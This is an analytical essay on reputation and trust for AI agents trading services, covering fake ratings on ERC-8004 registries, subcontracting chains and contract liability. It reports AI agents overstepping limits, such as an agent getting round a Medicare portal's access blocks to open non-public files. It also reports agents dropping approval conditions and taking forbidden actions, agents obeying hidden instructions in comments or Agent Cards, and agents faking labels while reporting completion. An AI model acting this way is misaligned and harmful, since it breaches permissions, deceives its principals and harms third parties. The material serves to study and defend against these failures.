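A new wallet usually needs currency to pay its first network fee, and the blockchain shows who sent it. The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder. They flagged reviewers that shared a source, including sources on another of the three blockchains. They left out cases where the funder was a program.

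Some groups of rating wallets look very artificial. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets linked by one funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets did nothing afterward.

But a shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange could look related, because an exchange may send withdrawals from an ordinary wallet. Customers of a platform that pays its users' first fees could also look related. The study calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, and it is safer to treat the percentages as the share of reviewers with a suspicious link. The study could also miss wallets that one person controls, since a careful attacker would fund each from a different source.

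The ratings that include a payment reference are a reason for caution. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that declared proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that nobody verifies the declared proof. It also traced 669 such ratings to real payments, all but one of which went into the same shared escrow program. Either somebody paid for hundreds of staged jobs, or the method flagged some real customers of one platform.

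Only some of the flagged ratings look like self-promotion. On Ethereum, they raised scores, most of all for agents that offered a service. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered the typical affected score by nine or ten points. That seems an odd thing to pay for, and may just be a by-product of automated rating.

Evidence that doesn't depend on funding supports the same conclusion. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever signed a payment to anyone of the type x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid in other ways, but it is hard to believe that 94% of genuine customers did. The 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base showed no detectable correlation between their two scores. If the ratings measured quality, the same agent should do roughly as well on both chains.

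### The standard's defence

An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard warned that anyone who averages ratings without filtering the reviewers is exposed to Sybil attacks. The deployed program calculates an average only if the caller names the reviewers to include. The designers expected other companies to rate the reviewers and sell more sophisticated scores, while the standard would only make the raw ratings public in a shared format.

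A program can reasonably defend itself against fake reviews by counting only ratings from firms it knows. If A counts ratings from only five such firms, B can create 10,000 reviewers without changing the result.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* replies that the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. Filtering by tag doesn't make ratings comparable when people use the same tag for different scales, and an outside scoring company has to start from the same unverified ratings. That seems right for a buyer like A. If A knew five firms that had hired B, it could ask them directly. The public registry would be most useful when A knows none of B's customers, but then A has nothing to filter the ratings by.

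The early draft had stricter rules. Scores had to lie between 0 and 100, which would have blocked the rating of −1,590. Buyers also needed the seller's signed permission to post a rating. That would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but a seller planning to cheat could have refused to sign. In the deployed version, anyone except the agent's owner and operators can post.

### Limits, medians and receipts

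The simplest fix is to restore the limits on the scale. Another is to replace the average with the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. The table starts with 20 honest ratings of exactly 90 and adds fake ratings of zero, the lowest score allowed.

| Fake ratings | Average | Median | Cost on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7 | 90 | 0.3 cents |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | 3 cents |
| 21 | 43.9 | 0 | 6 cents |
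| 160 | 10 | 0 | 43 cents |

Limiting the rating scale raises the number of fake ratings the attack needs from one to 160. Using the median blocks the attack until fake ratings outnumber honest ones. Both repairs are worth having because they stop a single angry or careless reviewer from ruining an agent's score, but neither stops an attacker willing to spend 43 cents. Counting each wallet only once helps against the reviewer who rated the same agent 1,181 times, but a reviewer can get around this by creating more wallets.

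Requiring a receipt raises the price much more, at least for attacks on a rival. If only paying customers could rate B, a rival would need to make 21 purchases at $200 each, or $4,200 in total, to lower B's median. A receipt protects a seller of two-cent labels less, because 21 purchases cost 42 cents.

Receipts do less to prevent self-praise, because a seller that buys from itself gets its money back. Ling and colleagues found that staged x402 payments cost almost nothing. A 5% marketplace commission would change that, since 20 fake sales at $200 would cost B $200, more than the $180 it keeps from one sham job. Scores would have to give more weight to larger payments, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests. Otherwise, B could make 20 fake sales at $1 and pay only $1 in commission. Honest sellers would also pay the commission, which would be $10 on every real job.

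### Trust that starts from known parties

Better formulas can't fully solve the problem. In their 2005 paper "Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms", Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric scoring rule is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial rules that ignore the ratings. A symmetric rule considers only who rated whom and treats all participants alike.

In the proof, B attacks by copying the whole market. It creates a fake for every real buyer and seller, and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The copy of the best seller then has the same position among the ratings as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score.

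A reputation system can avoid this problem by giving up symmetry and measuring trust from a particular starting point. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this type are Sybil-proof. One is maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes of limited width. Suppose A trusts two other buyers, the first for up to $300 and the second for up to $200. The first trusts B for up to $50 and the second trusts B for up to $100. At most $150 of trust can flow from A to B. If B creates 180 fake buyers who each trust it for a million dollars, the limit is still $150, because all of A's trust in B has to pass through the two real links.

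EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, is the best-known system that starts from known parties. Each participant *i* passes its trust on to the others in proportion to its good ratings of them, with *c*ᵢⱼ as the share that goes to *j*. The scores solve

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ + *a* *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is positive only for parties known in advance to be honest, and *a* is the fraction of trust that returns to them in every round. If no honest participant has ever rated B's group well, the whole group scores zero, however large it is.

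EigenTrust is not fully Sybil-proof, though. Once B has earned a little real trust, it can pass all of it to one fake partner that passes it straight back. With *a* at 0.2, this makes B's score about 2.8 times what it would be if B passed the trust to strangers, and adding more fake partners doesn't raise it further.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the flow idea to agents' payments. In its design, a payment goes through only if enough trust can flow from the buyer to the seller, and that trust is tied up until the buyer rates the job. A good or neutral rating releases the trust, and a bad one destroys it. With only $150 of trust available, A couldn't pay B $200 at once, but it could pay $100 for half the labels, approve them, and then pay $100 for the rest.

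A hostile buyer could also post bad ratings just to use up the trust between honest firms. In AgentValve, a buyer gains its first trust among honest sellers only by paying them and rating them well, and no path may exceed a fixed number of links. If the limit is four links, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust between other firms. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the losses stayed within the limits. Approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is trivial on a $200 job but too much for most x402 payments.

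The limit covers only the payment, and it depends on A's rating. If A doesn't notice the sham and approves it, the trust becomes available again, and B can repeat the trick.

Someone must also choose the honest parties at the start. New sellers have no links to these parties and therefore no trust. AgentValve lets a new seller buy its first link, which is essentially Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. Systems like this can make newcomers' dues explicit and perhaps smaller, but they can't remove those dues entirely.

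### One company that keeps the score

A central scoring body avoids several of these problems. It can find out who owns each seller, which makes whitewashing harder, and it can keep its fraud filters secret. Helixa already does a small version of this, though only buyers who use it benefit. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that Helixa calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for ERC-8004 agents on Base and ignores the registry's raw average.

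A marketplace that handles the payments can see which customers left no feedback. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis showed the value of this in a 2015 study of eBay. At least half of the sellers had a perfect feedback percentage, so the percentage hardly separated good sellers from bad ones. Many unhappy buyers had left without commenting. Nosko and Tadelis divided the number of positive comments by all of a seller's transactions, and this ratio predicted buyers' later behaviour much better than the feedback percentage did. A public registry can't calculate this ratio reliably, because it lacks a full count of the jobs an agent has done.

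People object to a central score because it gives power to whoever calculates it. Singh reports that participants in the early discussion of ERC-8004 opposed a single official score because it would encourage monopoly and give everyone one target to game. A scoring company that sellers pay would also have the same incentive as a reviewer that B chooses. But a marketplace that risks its own money, for instance by refunding buyers, has good reason to keep its scores accurate. Its score is therefore probably more useful for A's $200 job than anything in the open registries today.

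### When the model changes or somebody sells the identity

Even an honest record may be out of date, because a seller can change its model and keep its name. One AI developer raised this problem early in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, and Singh warns that ratings from before an update may not describe the current agent.

Part of B's record still applies after an update. If B has always refunded customers for bad work, that was the firm's decision, and the firm still has the same future business to lose. B's record of accuracy on sarcastic reviews, however, describes only the old model. A would therefore do better with two records, one for the firm's conduct and one for the model's results.

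A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum, posting as maceip, proposes that each check in the validation registry refer to a fingerprint that combines the principal, the agent's number, the code that ran and the limits on its authority. A reader could then see which program had earned a good result. But every update would produce a new fingerprint with no history, so a seller that updated every week would never have more than a week of history. Buyers could give old results partial weight after an update, but they would have to guess how much.

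Identities can also be sold, so the owner may change while the program stays the same. An ERC-8004 identity is an ordinary transferable token, and a seller can build up a clean record and sell it with the ratings included. The price of a clean record therefore limits the cost of whitewashing, which means replacing a bad identity with a new one. If clean, well-aged identities sell for $50, a cheat that gets caught can buy another for $50 and avoid being treated as a newcomer.

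The earlier calculation also suggests that a sham labeller can sometimes outbid an honest one for a clean record. Suppose such a record is the only way to get work and a quarter of shams become known. The record is then worth 80/(1 − *δ*) to an honest labeller and 180/(1 − 0.75*δ*) to a sham one, so it is worth more to the sham when *δ* is below 5/6. At 3/4, for example, it is worth about $411 to the sham labeller and $320 to the honest one.

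Singh advises buyers to check for changes of ownership before trusting a record. This is sensible, but it will raise many false alarms, because some platforms register agents in bulk and then hand the identity tokens to their users. One account on Base passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens this way. A buyer would have to check whether the transfer happened before or after the agent earned its ratings. Even that wouldn't reveal the sale of a whole company, because the token would stay in the same wallet.

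### Do AI agents use reputation well?

A reliable record is useful only if the buyer's agent acts on it sensibly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents decide how much to give one another, and each gift doubled in value for the recipient. Before deciding, the giver saw how the recipient had treated others. The most successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents, although all had the same kind of information. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these differences may not hold for current agents.

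*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (2025), by Siyue Ren and co-authors, let agents form opinions of each other from direct dealings and gossip, and cut ties with those they distrusted. This helped groups keep cooperating and isolated the exploiters. The agents preferred to share good news about others rather than bad. If agents that write ratings do the same, honest ratings will drift upwards, as they did on eBay, and fewer shams will become known.

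Reputation was the central issue in both experiments. Agents seem to do worse when they have other things to attend to. Buyers in the repeated market for hard-to-judge services looked mostly at the price, and fake praise swayed the weaker models in Microsoft's simulated market. None of these studies tested whether agents would ignore a record like the one on Base, where more than nine in ten reviewers look suspicious.

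A can use ordinary code to filter ratings instead of relying on its agent's judgement. The code could read the registry, keep only ratings from reviewers who are on A's list and have a verified payment to B, and give the model the count and median of those ratings. If no ratings pass the filter, the code should treat B as a newcomer, whatever its public score. It should also keep the reviewers' written comments away from the model, because anyone can post a comment with a hidden instruction in it.

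## Subcontracting chains and faults discovered late

The safeguards described so far mostly protect A in its dealings with B. But B pays C $50 to label the foreign-language reviews, say 2,000 of the 10,000. A did not choose C, has no contract with it and may not know it exists.

The table gives an invented example of what enters this chain at one end and what comes out at the other.

| What passes along | At the start | At the other end |
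|---|---|---|
| Task wording, from A to C | Judge a sarcastic review by what its writer meant | Mark each review as positive or negative |
| Data, from A to C | Review text, product name and star rating | Review text |
| Limit, from A to C | Label no review that mentions an injury until A's safety team clears it | Some reviews mention injuries, which A may want to look at |
| Results, from C to A | 2,000 labels, 150 of them marked as guesses | 2,000 labels somewhere in a file of 10,000 |
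| Claim of completion, from C to A | C's agent labelled every review and checked none of the labels | "Completed" |

In this example, B's agent shortened a request, C's agent did what the short version said, and B's agent merged two files, all without anyone lying or breaking into anything.

### Instructions that weaken on the way down

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one agent planned a piece of software and a second agent wrote it, seeing only the first agent's messages. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the planning agent knew a necessary detail but never passed it on. In one case the detail was the name of a data field, and without it the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the detail in 4 of 18 builds, and weaker models lost it more often.

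Limits can also remain in the text but stop restricting what agents do. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested it with tasks in which an action needed an approval that nobody had given. A reviewing agent always spotted the missing approval. A model then rewrote that finding as a summary or plan, and another agent received the rewritten version and chose the action. In one of their illustrations, the rewritten note still mentions the approval, but as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

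The last agent never took the forbidden action when the condition reached it unchanged. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes had weakened or lost the condition, and the agent took the forbidden action 31.9% of the time. Notes that deferred responsibility for the condition weakened it less often (76.7%) but led to the forbidden action more often (60.8%).

The tasks were artificial, and the last agent had instructions to rely on the note and not to treat caveats as binding. This setup probably raised the rate of forbidden actions, but it doesn't explain why the condition had dropped out of the notes. C's agent would likewise have only B's version of A's request.

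### Errors that travel back up

B's agent has to decide whether C's labels are any good, and seeing them may affect its judgement. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave agents enough evidence to answer a question alone, then compared their answers with and without another agent's message. Agents answered 2,667 questions correctly alone but got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these reversals, and in 77 the agent had copied the other agent's wrong answer.

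The messages also prevented many wrong answers, so ignoring other agents altogether would be a mistake. On questions where the message was right, removing it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Neither telling the agent to put its own evidence first nor having it answer once before it saw the message reduced the copying.

This suggests that B should hide C's labels from the checking model. The model could label a sample of the foreign-language reviews itself, and ordinary code could compare the two sets of labels and send any disagreements to a person.

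### Small failure rates over many steps

If each step in a job succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is about 90% over five steps (0.98⁵) and 82% over ten (0.98¹⁰). Even this short chain has five steps: A's agent writes the request, B's agent divides it, C's agent labels its share, B's agent merges the files, and A's agent loads the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation with a 3% loss of the principal's intent at each handoff, which comes to a total loss of about 14% over five agents and 26% over ten.

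Real failures are not independent, partly because agents copy errors from the messages they receive. Several agents in a chain may also run on the same model and so fail on the same reviews.

If all five steps failed on exactly the same 2% of jobs, 98% of jobs would succeed instead of 90%. But shared failures also make checking less effective. Suppose C's model mislabels 40 of its 2,000 reviews, and B rechecks them all with a model that also errs 2% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, fewer than one of the 40 mistakes should get past B on average. If B's agent uses the same model as C's, all 40 might get through. AI judges have the same weakness when they share a model with the seller.

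A shared model can also fail for many firms at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, warns that dependence on a few models creates a "cognitive monoculture" in which one fault can set off a cascade of failures. If an update made a popular model worse at recognizing sarcasm, A could replace B and C with two other firms that use the model and get the same bad labels. A hidden instruction that fools one agent might also fool every other agent on that model.

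### Why trust in B doesn't extend to C

A may have good reasons to trust B. It might have checked B's company credential and record, tested B's agent on 500 reviews, and seen B post a deposit. None of this is evidence about C. The 500 test reviews may all have been in English, and the deposit is B's money.

C also has an incentive to cheat. If honest labelling costs C $35 and sham labelling costs $5, C keeps $15 of its $50 fee by doing the work honestly and $45 by faking it. B could have an expert check 100 of C's labels, but at 30 seconds each and $25 an hour that would cost about $21, a quarter of B's profit on the job. If A's reviewer is unlikely to notice bad foreign-language labels, B gains by skipping the check.

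A therefore relies on B's ability to choose and supervise suppliers, which is a different skill from labelling reviews. Tomašev and colleagues accept that A often can't monitor C directly, and suggest that an independent body certify how B monitors its suppliers. They add that an agent may be good at a task but not know enough to judge other agents, and that such an agent should consult an outside verifier before it subcontracts.

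Subcontracting can also undermine a second opinion. Suppose A pays firm E to check B's labels, and E hires C for the foreign-language part without telling A. C is then checking its own labels, while A believes that two firms agree. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, list "false corroboration from shared provenance" among thirteen risks for groups of agents working inside a company. This risk should be harder to spot between companies, because nobody can see the whole chain.

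### Do agents believe other agents too readily?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models the same harmful request by different routes. All 18 carried it out when another agent passed it on, including models that had refused it by another route. This is weak evidence that models trust other agents more than users, because 17 of the 18 also obeyed when the request came in a user's prompt. The models also date from mid-2025.

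Other studies don't show a consistent preference for agents over people. Gong and colleagues labelled the same message as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or not at all, and found no significant difference in how often it misled the reader. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that, in three models, suggestions on moral questions had a larger estimated effect when attributed to a user than when attributed to another AI. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studied only interactions between agents. Across 1,488 interaction chains, greater trust was associated with a greater risk of exposing sensitive information.

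There is better evidence that agents often act on whatever text reaches them. Labelling C's messages as coming from an outside firm would probably do little to protect B's agent. Removing the agent's ability to do anything harmful with those messages should help more.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented recent case of late discovery comes from outside commerce. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the blocks and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

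The delay had several parts:

- Nobody noticed for about two months. The government's own systems failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after their attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July.
- OpenAI then waited almost four weeks. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. According to the blog post Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.
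- The notice was an email to a public mailbox. The agency that received it took until 15 September to report the incident to Australia's cyber security centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The operator was one of the best-known AI companies in the world, so trouble identifying it did not cause the delay. Knowing who ran the agent neither kept the agent within permitted limits nor led to a prompt warning. One case can't show how common such delays are, and no contract required OpenAI to report to Australia by a deadline.

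A chain of firms could add to the delay, because each firm may investigate before telling its customer. Suppose C takes 58 days to find that its model mislabelled the reviews, and then C and B each take 26 days to pass on the news, which roughly matches OpenAI's timing. A hears on day 110, after the escrow program has paid B and returned its deposit. If A had paid by card, it would have about ten days left to request a chargeback under the common 120-day limit. If the fault had started with a subcontractor of C's, A would hear on day 136, after the limit.

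A contract can set a deadline for warnings, such as two days after a firm first suspects a fault, and allow the firm to send details later. It can also require each firm to keep its records for a year, because C may have replaced its model and deleted its logs by the time A asks what happened. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reputation score when an error surfaces after the period for disputes has ended. This gives B a reason to fix the error if B wants to keep trading under the same name.

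### Signed records at each step

Researchers have tested three of the possible countermeasures: signed instructions, restored conditions and prompts to check authority. Tomašev and colleagues also propose signed reports, value caps, automatic halts and human checkpoints as parts of a framework, but without test results.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of signing. An agent read a request and listed each requirement as an exact quotation with a rule that software could check. Ordinary code signed the list, and other agents used it to reach a decision. Code then checked the decision against the list and blocked it if it broke a rule.

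Under three kinds of attack, the small model Qwen3-8B made decisions that broke a requirement in 69.4% of runs with structured messages that nobody signed or checked, and in 9.0% of runs with the signed system. When the attacker rewrote the list on its way between agents, unsigned lists led to violations in 79.2% of runs and signed lists in none. But the signed system detected the change and refused to act in almost all those runs, so an attacker could still stop the work.

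Signing also preserves errors introduced before the signature. When Chen and colleagues planted one malicious line before the agent wrote its list, violations with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% for another small model, gemma-4-12b. The signatures on the corrupted lists were valid. Extra checks before signing stopped all these attacks but refused 11% to 46% of honest requests, depending on the model. The researchers call this result a best case because they built the checks around the same attacks.

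For the labelling job, A could write and sign its own requirements and oblige B to forward them to C word for word. C's agent would then see the rule about injuries as A wrote it. Sun and colleagues' results support this. Restoring the full condition to weakened notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the "stop" label was enough, while naming the missing approval without that label barely helped. Code could also enforce the injury rule by rejecting any label on a row that A's safety team hasn't cleared, but it couldn't enforce the rule about sarcasm.

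Records can also pass back up the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose that C sign its result, B check it and sign a report, and A receive both. If A later finds a bad label, it can tell whether C delivered it or B changed it. But B's signature doesn't prove that B checked anything, and B could sign a quality score it made up.

Firms would have to add most of this themselves. Chen and colleagues note that A2A lets a seller sign its Agent Card but has no fields for protecting the messages that follow. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, found no tamper-evident log in A2A version 1.0.1 either. An official extension adds reference numbers that help firms match their logs, but these don't show whether someone has edited a log.

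### Disclosing who did which rows

A could require B to name its subcontractors and get approval for each. If the reviews contain personal data, such as customers' names, European data protection law generally requires B to get A's written authorisation before bringing in C, and to bind C to the same data protection duties. For other work, A has to put such terms in the contract. The terms should also bind every further subcontractor, since C could otherwise hand the reviews to a firm that never agreed to delete them.

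Approval takes time, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to a customer who could go to C directly. A can get much of the benefit without learning the supplier's name if B marks the rows that somebody else labelled. Suppose C labels all 2,000 of its reviews positive and 30% of those labels are wrong, while B's own labels are 99% accurate. A reviewer who draws 20 rows from the whole file, and fails it on two mismatches, has about a 40% chance of catching the problem. Drawing the 20 rows from C's part raises the chance to about 99%. This works only if the reviewer can read the languages and B is honest about which rows it passed on.

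### Caps, halts and people

Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of transactions for agents with little reputation. But each firm in a chain can stay under its own cap while the total exceeds what A would have allowed. Ma and colleagues built a simulated company with this flaw, in which several service agents could each compensate the same customer within their own limits but together exceed the company's maximum. A single company can fix this with a shared ledger, but A, B and C would have to agree on who keeps it. For this job, A might do better to cap the number of rows B may pass on.

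An automatic halt would cancel an agent's access, and that of every agent below it in the chain, if the agent's reputation suddenly dropped or its behaviour looked suspicious. This could stop C's agent from reading more of A's data within seconds. But if the halt relied on raw ERC-8004 scores, a rival could shut B out with one fake rating. False alarms also add up, so if each of five agents wrongly halted 2% of good jobs, about 10% of good jobs would stop. Halting also can't recall labels that A has already used.

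Stopping to ask a person is slower but more flexible. Tomašev and colleagues propose points in the chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything below it or stop and get new authority from its principal. Sun and colleagues found that, with the weakened notes left unchanged, a prompt to request human approval cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero, and a milder prompt to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%. The study did not test whether a busy manager would give a sensible answer. A2A has no standard step for referring a decision to a person, according to Kang and Diponegoro, so each firm would have to build its own.

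Too many requests would cause what Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue, so A could consult its manager only when B wants to use a subcontractor that A has never dealt with, and again just before A acts on the labels. Acting on faulty labels causes the $2,000 loss, whichever firm made the mistake, so before A acts, an expert could compare a few dozen labels, including some of C's, with the original reviews.

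## Liability, disputes and insurance when a deal fails

If nobody catches the bad labels in time, A loses $2,000 by acting on them and will want another firm to pay. Software can't own money or appear in court, so A needs a claim against B itself. That claim depends first on whether two programs can commit the firms they act for to a contract.

### Whether two agents can make a contract

Two AI agents can usually form a contract with each other. The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract by dealing with each other, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). The federal E-SIGN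 Act, which also applies in New York, protects such contracts as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as its user's tool and held that the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use it. They assumed that it could act only within its preset programming, but expected courts to adapt if programs ever learned to devise their own instructions.

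The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on how to decide whose action an output counts as. If they don't, it counts as the action of whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

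If A's agent accepts B's offer, A owes B $200 and B owes A the labels. Neither text sets what B must pay if the labels are bad. The Model Law also doesn't settle claims against the company that supplied an agent, which fall under other law.

### An offer of $2

Suppose B's agent offers to do the job for $2 instead of $200, and A's agent accepts. Under both texts, the offer counts as B's own. It is less clear whether B can withdraw from the deal.

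UETA has a special rule for a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, but the rule doesn't cover mistakes made by the agent. Under another rule, if A and B have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors but only B follows it, B can cancel the deal, provided that the procedure would have revealed the error to A. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

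Under US contract law, B can usually cancel if A had reason to know of the mistake and B had not taken the risk of making it. A court might decide that B took that risk by deploying software it knew could make errors. It is also hard to establish what A knew when nobody at A saw the offer.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, trading programs bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, found that he had not foreseen such a mistake, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the price. The majority's test suits a program whose pricing rules somebody wrote, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because possibly nobody at A decided how the model should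 respond to an offer of $2.

Under an optional article of the Model Law, which countries can choose to adopt, A could not rely on the offer if B could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it, and A knew or should have known that B did not expect it. B would probably not be bound by the $2 deal. But if B's agent haggled badly and agreed to $110, A would have no reason to suspect an error, and B would have to do the work at a $10 loss.

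UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining what a firm intends or knows when its software acts alone, but left the question to judges. Two countries could therefore enact the same law and still reach different results.

### A firm's responsibility for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to give it to him.

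The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The same reasoning would help A if B's agent falsely claimed 98% accuracy. But the decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a consumer dealing with a large company, and a tribunal might expect a business like A to check more. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and A would need an equally clear record of what B's agent claimed.

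### Can a website turn an agent away?

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns access to a website, but it also depends on who counts as acting when an agent acts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, and sued in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues.

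The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether agents can legally access platforms for their users.

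However, the decision doesn't give agents a general right of entry. The Ninth Circuit limited it to the meaning of "access" under the two laws and the facts before it, and did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its contract with users. It can also try to block agents, although Perplexity had chosen not to send the label that would have identified its assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September.

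Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the court something that its own servers contradicted. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a district judge dismissed some of the amended suit but let the claims about the iPhone and iPad assistant proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

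The August ruling has a drawback for users. If the user is the one visiting the site, the site can more easily hold the user to its terms. For example, if A's agent searches for labellers on a marketplace that bans agents, A may be the one breaking the rules.

### Three ways the labelling job can fail

**B's agent cheats.** B is responsible even if its agent decided to skip the work, because the agent's actions count as B's. A could claim back its $200 and seek the $2,000 it later lost. Under ordinary contract law, A recovers the later loss only if B could have foreseen it when they made the deal, so A's agent should state in the order what the labels are for.

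B's terms may still block the larger claim. Suppliers often limit their liability to the price paid. B makes $80 on an honest job and could owe $2,200 on a failed one, so without a limit it would lose money if more than about 3.6% of its honest jobs ended in such claims. Courts generally don't let a firm that has committed fraud rely on such a limit. But fraud requires a person who lied or didn't care whether a claim was true, and A may struggle to find such a person if the agent faked the labels without anyone at B knowing.

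**A's agent is manipulated.** Firm D hid an instruction in its Agent Card, charged $249 and delivered sham labels. The order counts as A's, but A could probably cancel it because D obtained it by deception. The optional article in the Model Law might also help, since it covers interference with an agent. D could reply that such attacks are common enough for A to have expected one. This argument is weak coming from the attacker, but the article requires a court to consider what A could reasonably have expected.

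A is in a worse position if a stranger planted the instruction. Suppose a hidden line in a web page makes A's agent order labels for the wrong product's reviews, and B, unaware of this, does the work well. B can keep the $200. A can pursue the stranger, if it can find them, or the company that supplied A's agent, though that company's terms probably limit its liability.

**C's agent fails.** A has no contract with C, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages to a non-customer for a purely financial loss. But B promised A the whole file, so B remains responsible for the part it delegated to C. B can then claim against C, but C may have limited its liability to its $50 fee.

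| What happened | Whom A can pursue | A's claim with no limit on liability | If liability stops at the price | Who else may bear a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B faked the labels | B | $2,200 | $200 | Nobody |
| D manipulated A's agent and sent sham labels | D | $2,249 | $249, although fraud should defeat the limit | Nobody |
| A stranger manipulated A's agent, and B worked honestly | The stranger, and perhaps the agent's supplier | $200 | Depends on the supplier's fees | Nobody |
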